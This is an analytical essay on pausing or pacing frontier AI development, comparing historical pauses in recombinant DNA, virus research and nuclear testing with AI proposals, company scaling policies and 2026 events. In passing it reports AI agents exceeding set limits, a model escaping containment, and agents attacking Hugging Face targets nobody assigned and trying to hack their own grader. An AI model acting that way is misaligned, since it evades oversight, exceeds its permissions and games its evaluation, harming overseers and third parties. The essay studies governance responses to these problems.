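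But waiting too long to start a pause is dangerous. Gan examines a 12-month pause in which companies move their research compute to safety, in a scenario where safety research becomes more productive as models improve but older findings gradually lose their value. The best time to start is 9.2 months into the 18-month period, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 48 percentage points. If a regulator also wants to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below roughly 14 percent, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little about the final models if it starts earlier, and the risk has passed the limit if it starts later. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate how narrow the window could be.

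To time a pause for such a window, a government would need to know how close AI was to the dangerous level. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) treats such risk evaluation as a separate requirement for safe development, alongside safety research and the ability to restrain AI. The redactions in METR's report suggest that outsiders may not get this information in time.

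Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nothing slows it. Jurkovic argues that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company solves alignment during an intelligence explosion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. Under Lifland's proposal, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

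In Lifland's plan, the early pause is valuable mainly for the agreement it might produce, since Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years. If there is no agreement, the United States will have given up part of its lead and companies will resume work with an overhang. Leicht (2026) makes a similar objection to pauses in general in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writing that it seems like a "blunder" to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. An early pause could also use up political support that governments would need when AI was more dangerous, or it could give them the experience to pause again. Both predictions are guesses about politics without a first pause to learn from, and a better estimate of *k* would not settle them.

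## What research and institutions can do with a set amount of time

A delay reduces the danger from AI only if people use it well. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposal on the grounds that nobody could say what the extra time was for. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. Amodei writes that studying alignment on them felt like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

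This argument applies to alignment research, but legislators did not need a better model in 2023 to write a liability law or hire inspectors. The people who asked for the pause had such work in mind.

### The 2023 list of tasks

Three weeks after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) recommended seven measures to governments. It recommended that they require independent audits of powerful models before release, make access to large amounts of compute depend on a risk assessment, set up national AI agencies, and make developers liable for harm. It also recommended requiring hidden markings in models so that owners could trace leaks, funding more safety research, and developing standards for identifying AI-generated content. The letter had already named several of these measures (Fortune, 2023).

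Only one of the seven tasks was research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited an estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe, while private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022. It proposed that any new national AI laboratory spend at least a quarter of its resources on safety. Most of the other tasks needed a law, a regulator or a public budget. FLI did not rank the tasks, set a timetable, or say which ones governments could finish before training resumed.

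It conceded that the tasks "may not be fully achievable within a six month window", but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. The history of the EU's AI Act gives this some support. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, included no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament was still working on its version. Lawmakers then had to add rules for the models behind it, and negotiators argued over those rules until December 2023.

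But the product that disrupted the draft was already in use when the letter came out, and a pause on larger models would not have removed it. The law took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force. A six-month pause would have kept the technology it regulates from changing for about 15 percent of that time.

### How long such work takes

The work on FLI's list has taken anywhere from a few months to several years.

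| Work | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | Draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 months |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | 6 months |
| US National Science Foundation grants for safe AI systems | Call for proposals, early 2023 | First grants, October 2023 | About 8 months |
| US guide to managing AI risks (voluntary) | Act of Congress, January 2021 | Published, January 2023 | 2 years |
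| EU AI Office's power to fine model developers | Office founded, January 2024 | Power due to begin, August 2026 | 2.5 years |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |

The two results that came within six months needed no vote in a legislature. Chinese regulators wrote their rules under existing laws. The British government had money and could hire quickly, but its institute had no legal power to make companies hand over models. Agreement among many parties took much longer, and the AI Act still needed technical standards after it passed. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

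Companies can also write rules for themselves fairly quickly. Several made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, four months after the letter. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to stop development if they lacked the safeguards those thresholds required. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a company standard of this kind, to December 2023, and nobody had paused development to make time for it.

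Rules that a government can write quickly may not last. In October 2023, Biden's executive order on AI gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, many due within 90 to 270 days, and the White House reported that the agencies met those deadlines. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A law passed by Congress would have taken longer to write, but also longer to repeal.

Safety research is hard to schedule. In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to align superintelligence and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute, so time was not its main shortage.

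Researchers' estimates of the time they need also vary widely. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to fund much of the field, argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that adequate information security could take years to build, that nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come, and that even decades might not be enough. Lifland does not believe that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He and Amodei disagree partly about the goal, since a year or two of research might greatly reduce a large risk without making it small. All of these estimates are longer than six months, though six months is long enough to test a monitoring method or find a flaw in one.

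*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that within four years, AI models went from barely producing a usable line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Over a similar period, the EU took more than three years to agree on one law. A pause helps institutions catch up only if they keep working at their usual speed or faster while AI progress stops, and past pauses give some idea of whether they do.

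### Pauses in biology

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute reassured readers that society had "hit pause on other technologies" before. The precedent that pause supporters cite most often began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal Science. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared that they might create dangerous microbes by accident. Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they had a better idea of the hazards or a way to contain them. The group set no end date, but it asked for an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines.

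The NIH appointed the committee in October. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference center in California. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so participants could concentrate on laboratory safety. They drafted a statement on the last night, and the participants approved most of it the next morning. The statement allowed most experiments to resume with precautions that matched their estimated risk, and continued to rule out the most dangerous ones.

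The halt lasted seven months, and as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it. American researchers then worked under the Asilomar recommendations for 16 months, until the NIH issued formal guidelines. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, after further work suggested that the original fears were exaggerated.

In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research for three months. It appointed a panel of residents from outside the field to decide whether the work was safe enough for the city. The panel needed longer, so the council extended the pause. In January 1977, the panel recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made these local law the following month.

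In January 2012, after two laboratories made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, 39 virus researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work so that governments and international organizations could discuss its risks and benefits. Sixty days was enough time to hold a meeting at the World Health Organization but not to settle anything, and the researchers extended the pause to a year. They ended it in January 2013 for countries that had decided on safety conditions, and the US government published its own funding rules a month later.

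In October 2014, after several safety lapses in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was conditional and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It halted about 20 projects, though the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. A federal advisory board was to study the risks and benefits and recommend what to do.

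The board took 19 months to produce its final report, and the government took another 19 to adopt a policy. When the pause ended in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services had a new procedure for reviewing risky proposals one by one. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the next five years, and critics thought the definition of a risky project was too narrow. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024.

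That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a pathogen more harmful, at least until the replacement was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. They missed that deadline in early September, which left researchers with the suspension still in force and no final rules on what they could do.

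### Pauses in nuclear testing

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year and to renew the offer annually if talks on a test ban and inspections made progress. The talks opened in Geneva that October. The United States and Britain stopped testing, and the Soviet Union stopped after conducting two more tests in early November.

The negotiators did not finish in a year, largely because they couldn't agree on how to detect small underground explosions or how many inspections to allow. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume tests but promised to give notice first. None of the three countries tested for another 20 months, even though the formal commitment had ended. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

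Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume. The government announced the decision at the end of August and carried out the first test on September 1. More than 50 followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. Countries carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

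The pause had still given people time for useful work. American scientists persuaded their government to fund a large research program on detecting explosions, which led to a worldwide network of standardized seismographs. The diplomats' work at Geneva also contributed to the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground. But it came almost two years after the pause collapsed, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a new reason to agree.

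A second American pause turned out differently. In October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that stopped nuclear tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly to make weapons safer and more reliable, until September 1996. After that, it banned tests unless another country conducted one. It also required the president to give Congress a plan for achieving a worldwide ban by then.

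When the nine months ran out in July 1993, President Bill Clinton extended the pause for at least 15 months, on the understanding that other countries would not test. China tested that October, but Clinton extended the pause again in March 1994 and January 1995. The United States never carried out the 15 permitted tests. Congress instead funded a program to check old weapons through computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all tests in September 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the pause was still in force decades after it was due to end.

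This pause was easier to extend because the Cold War was over, Russia and France had already stopped testing, and the United States had results from more than 1,000 earlier tests. The pause also gave weapons scientists other work to do, whereas during the 1958 pause they had mostly waited. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

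### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, after its AI agents exceeded limits the company had set. Both pauses were far shorter than the one FLI had asked for, and they applied only to OpenAI.

The first example appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this only afterward, so outsiders can't tell whether it had decided on the length in advance. Staff used the time to strengthen and test the isolated computer systems in which OpenAI trains its models, and to extend monitoring to more of its research.

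The two weeks were part of a longer slowdown. When OpenAI published the post, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

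A month later, those improvements proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the new incident to September 20. This time the company announced a condition: training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safety staff thought it "didn't quite meet the bar".

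OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents search for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company also barred internet access during frontier training.

During the pause, OpenAI also published its first guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for safety cases before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and was still working on a framework. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had safeguards covering research,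 use by its own staff, and public release.

### What the pauses produced

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it | Work assigned | What existed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists understood or could contain the hazards | 7 months | Agreement at Asilomar | A meeting, a risk committee and guidelines | Interim rules at once, NIH guidelines after 16 more months |
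| Cambridge, 1976 | 3 months | 7 months | City law | Review by a residents' panel | Local safety rules |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Researchers' decision | International discussion | Safety conditions in some countries, US funding rules a month later |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 3 years 2 months | New policy | Risk study and recommendations | Case-by-case review, which officials seldom used |
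| US virus research funding, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Longer than 120 days | Nothing by the deadline | A replacement for the 2024 policy | No new policy at the deadline |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year, renewable | 2 years 10 months | Soviet tests | A test-ban treaty with inspections | Better detection research, but no treaty until 1963 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | Decades | Presidents kept extending it | A plan for a complete test ban | A way to check weapons without tests, and a treaty the US did not ratify |
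| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not announced in advance | 2 weeks | OpenAI's decision | Stronger isolation and monitoring | New monitoring rules, with the largest run still on hold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards | 11 days | OpenAI's decision | Finding and fixing weaknesses | Training without internet access, early safety case guidelines |

People who favor fixed-length pauses often argue that a deadline helps people focus. The best support for this is Asilomar, where the participants had four days to agree and wrote their statement on the last night. That deadline was for the meeting, though, and the pause itself had none. In Cambridge, the three-month limit forced the council to decide whether to extend the pause, and the panel finished soon after the extension. The 1992 law also forced Clinton to choose between more tests and a longer pause by the summer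 of 1993.

Deadlines did much less to produce agreement among governments or new federal policy. The bird flu researchers missed their 60-day target, the Geneva negotiators missed their one-year target, and the officials in 2025 missed their 120-day target. In the successful cases, one group had a fairly narrow question to answer and could finish without anyone else's approval. That was also true of the agencies working under Biden's 2023 order and of OpenAI in September. OpenAI had no deadline, but its frontier training was standing idle, which probably put enough pressure on it to finish in 11 days.

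Most of the tasks on FLI's list fall into the slower group. In six months, an agency could draft audit standards, a government could fund an institute, and companies could agree on a testing procedure. An AI agency with legal powers or a new liability law would almost certainly take longer. A government that wanted results from a six-month pause would therefore have to do much of the work beforehand, so that the pause covered the last stage of a negotiation.

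### Whether everyone waits it out

Critics of fixed-duration pauses worry that companies would wait for the end date and then resume as before. Nuclear history offers two examples. Soviet scientists could not have carried out more than 50 tests in two months after an earlier pause without preparing extensively during it, and preparations were much harder to detect than tests. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for five months and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration declined and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times but ended it in February 1987, after more than 18 months without an American concession.

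OpenAI's August pause carried the same risk on a smaller scale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic had not stopped, so it did not need to wait for OpenAI's pause to end. In September, Sam Altman talked to OpenAI staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be difficult, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

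Yet anyone who planned around the original end dates would usually have been wrong. Every pause in the table that began with a set length outlasted it: Cambridge's by four months, the bird flu researchers' by ten, the 1958 nuclear pause by nearly two years, and the 1992 one by decades. Once people have stopped, whoever resumes first has to justify doing so, while extending the pause takes only another announcement. A company facing a six-month AI pause might therefore doubt that it would end on time, which would give the company less reason to stockpile chips for the restart and more reason to oppose the pause in the first place. However, these pauses are all well known, and one that expired quietly and changed nothing would be less likely to appear in histories of the subject.

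Whether people work during a pause or just wait also depends on who wants it to end. Berg and his colleagues wanted to do the experiments they had put off, and they helped write the rules that would allow them. OpenAI wanted to train its models and had to fix its systems first. In FLI's plan, legislators and regulators would have done most of the work, although the companies had the most interest in resuming. With a fixed end date, the companies could resume whether or not a law had passed, so they had little reason to help pass one and might even have gained by slowing it down.

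Letting the people who want to resume decide when the work is done also has a drawback. OpenAI set its condition in September and was also the one to judge that the condition had been met. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this. The Asilomar scientists were also judging their own field, which was one reason the Cambridge council wanted a panel of outsiders.

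### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biology and nuclear pauses involved few people or few governments. In 1974, the methods for recombining DNA were so new that one conference could bring together many of the people who used them. In 1958, only three countries had tested nuclear weapons. A pause on the largest AI training runs would also bind only a handful of companies, so the comparison holds better here than critics usually allow. But those companies' competitors are months behind them, whereas France was the only new country to test a bomb during the first nuclear pause. A long AI pause would therefore have to bind more and more companies to remain effective.

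Public money was the main tool in biology. The NIH paid for much of the American research and could attach conditions to its grants, so the government could set rules without a new law. Even in the 1970s, these conditions did not cover private companies. Congress considered bills to extend the NIH guidelines to them, but none became law, so compliance remained voluntary for companies. The 2014 pause was also a pause in federal funding. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants. It would need a law, an existing emergency power or the companies' agreement.

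Stopping also hurts an AI company more than it hurt a university biologist, who lost some months of results but could work on something else. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much compute as running it. A two-week pause may be acceptable to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but a six-month pause while its rivals continued would be much harder to defend to investors.

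Only some nuclear tests were easy to detect. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can collect, and a large underground one shakes the ground thousands of miles away. Small underground tests were so hard to tell from earthquakes that the 1963 treaty left out underground testing. A training run produces no such signal beyond the data center. Nobody outside a laboratory could have detected the DNA experiments that scientists paused in 1974 either. That pause relied on trust between scientists who knew one another and published their results, while frontier AI companies keep much of their research secret.

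AI also differs in that it can do some of the technical work itself, which could make a short pause more productive. OpenAI's agents searched its systems for weaknesses in days, while people might have needed months. If AI can do more of this work, a pause of a few weeks could finish testing that would once have taken most of a year. Legislators could also draft faster with AI's help, but they would still need time to consult the public, negotiate and vote. A panel today would need about as long to learn about AI as the Cambridge residents needed to learn enough molecular biology to judge it.

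## Replacing end dates with conditions and speed limits

Past pauses with a set length usually ran longer than planned, so the end date served mainly as a time to decide whether to continue. Since 2023, most people who want to slow AI have stopped proposing an end date. Some would stop development when a model becomes dangerous, or ban development until experts agree that it is safe. Others would build the means to slow down now and decide later whether to use them, or would let development continue under a speed limit. All of these plans need someone to judge when they apply, and several leave that judgment to a frontier company.

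### Company promises to stop

Anthropic made the best-known promise of a conditional pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, and required stronger security and safeguards at each level. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until they were. The trigger was a test result, such as one showing that a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself.

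In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made a similar promise at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. No government could enforce the promise.

A test may not show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A less careful developer could have used the same doubt to justify proceeding without them.

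A company can also rewrite the condition. About a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems handling model weights. Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

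Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy. It dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards fell behind and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. On its own, it would publish regular risk reports and goals for its safety work. It still promised to delay dangerous models, but only if it believed it had a significant lead.

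Anthropic cited rivals' progress as one of its reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy adds that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also had reasons that did not depend on rivals: tests had not produced clear thresholds, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security by itself.

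Anthropic has since repeated the argument about rivals. Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, quotes the company as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a reasonable objection to pausing alone. But the revised promise lapses in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also gives a rival little reason to stop, since the rival can end Anthropic's restraint by catching up.

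Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes in his November essay that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition does not depend on a lead, but he names no test that would change the company's mind and no outsider who could decide that it should.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes banning superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

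The Statement reverses the burden of proof in the company policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy let development continue until a test revealed a danger, whereas the Statement starts with a ban and requires developers to persuade others that they can proceed safely. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures.

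Scientists and the public would be the judges, so companies couldn't declare their own work safe. But the Statement doesn't specify how to measure agreement. A "broad" consensus could mean a clear majority of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and public support could be measured by a poll, a vote in one country, or something global. A government that adopted the ban would have to settle these questions in law, and companies would have a strong interest in the answers.

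The law would also have to specify where the ban begins. Companies approach superintelligence through a series of models, and nobody may know beforehand which one will reach it. A workable law would probably need to ban something easier to observe, such as training runs above a certain size or AI research done without human involvement. Each substitute would allow some dangerous work or stop some harmless work.

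Critics can object that the conditions may never be met, since scientists may not agree that a system is safe before anyone has built one. The ban would then be permanent. Supporters can accept this, because they don't think anyone should build superintelligence without a convincing case that it is safe. The public seems closer to the supporters. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Institute published with the Statement, 64 percent said that developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it, though this figure combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one. Only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development.

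### Building the ability to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees at one count and 1,386 later, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The reason it gives is that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and society may need "the option to buy time".

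This request leaves open what would trigger a slowdown, how much to slow down, and who would decide. That probably helped it attract people who would disagree about those questions, including Amodei, senior staff at Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

The employees do not list the tools, which would presumably include the chip tracking that the 2023 pause would have needed. Governments would also need a way to measure how much research AI is doing, and inspectors would have to check both the chips and the research without exposing trade secrets. Such tools could take years to develop, so starting work on them only after everyone agrees that a slowdown is necessary might be too late.

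John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In a trust dilemma, such knowledge could make each company think its rivals more likely to hold back. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. But the signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and the statement doesn't commit any company to anything.

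Its weakness is that the tools might never be built or used. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depends on investors' hopes for AI, and that companies and policymakers fear a slowdown by one country would let China take the lead. A government with those worries may not want to make a slowdown easier. The best argument for helping anyway is that the same tools would show what China was doing, but that might not be enough. In a comment on the statement, Alex Zhao of OpenAI compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

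### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed starting to slow down AI development for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

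Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Without them, a company could claim to have slowed down and nobody outside would know whether it was true. Anthropic adopted this step on its own and had begun working with evaluators by November.

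Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order.

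*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within hours, Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Two days later, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Grech observed that by September 17, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had endorsed. Their endorsements had also committed them to little, since Altman's only concrete promise was about evaluators, Musk made none, and neither agreed to a particular speed.

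### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei became more specific on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, allow tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the overall pace of frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves in a rapid cycle.

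The speed limit is a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. This wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research immediately. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

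A waiting period limits how often one model can help build the next. If the wait is *w* days, at most 365/*w* such steps fit into a year, however fast the models work. That is 26 steps with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait will hardly affect the number of steps as long as companies take months to build each model, but it would matter more if AI reduced that time to weeks.

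The wait also delays progress by less than its full length, because the previous model can continue the research. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, the delay is

*w*(1 − 1/*r*).

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. The delay grows with the size of each improvement, which is useful because large improvements most need checking, but it never exceeds the length of the wait, *w*.

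Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If rapid self-improvement went through six more generations of Anthropic's models, as he supposes, the voluntary waits would add up to no more than 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step". Investors did not seem alarmed by it. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though shares can rise for many reasons.

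Definitions could weaken even a longer wait, because a company would have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. Better software for managing chips, for example, might speed up both safety work and the training of the next model. Under the voluntary version, Anthropic makes these decisions. A law could give the decisions to a regulator, and embedded evaluators could check whether the company's staff were using the new model for forbidden work.

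### How much slowing the lead over China allows

Amodei argues that the danger from AI calls for a slowdown, but race framing limits how much of one he would accept. In passages discussed by Bauschard, he warns of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China gets ahead, and argues that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead.

This permits less than it may seem to. Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months, both countries would normally advance at the same speed, and the United States slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while China does not. The lead lasts for

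*L*/(1 − *s*)

months, and by then American AI is *L* months behind where it would have been. With Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead, companies could work at half speed for 14 months or stop completely for seven. Either way, they gain seven months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so on these assumptions the current lead would not buy enough time.

The true limit could be higher because Chinese companies learn from American models, so a slower American frontier would probably slow them too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The country could also gain time by widening its lead or persuading China to slow down, and Amodei's plan includes both.

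These two aims work against each other. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei used the September essay to urge Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator quoted in the Global Times, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would gain commercially from restrictions on China.

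Amodei could respond that export controls make an agreement more likely, because China has more reason to negotiate if it can't catch up. That is possible, but Chinese officials could also conclude that building their own chips, as they were already trying to do, is the quickest way to escape American pressure. The November essay supports the new US–China channel for AI incidents but still calls for keeping the export controls.

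Anthropic used race framing more directly in an essay about two scenarios for 2028, where it wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Bauschard argues that Amodei uses this idea inconsistently, because he warns that AI might escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes that it will remain an obedient tool of whichever state owns it when he discusses China. Amodei does also say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. But if neither country can control its most advanced AI, building it before China does would not solve that problem.

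### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

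- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They should also prevent models from hacking into systems.
- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

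The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open turning these measures into law later but creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

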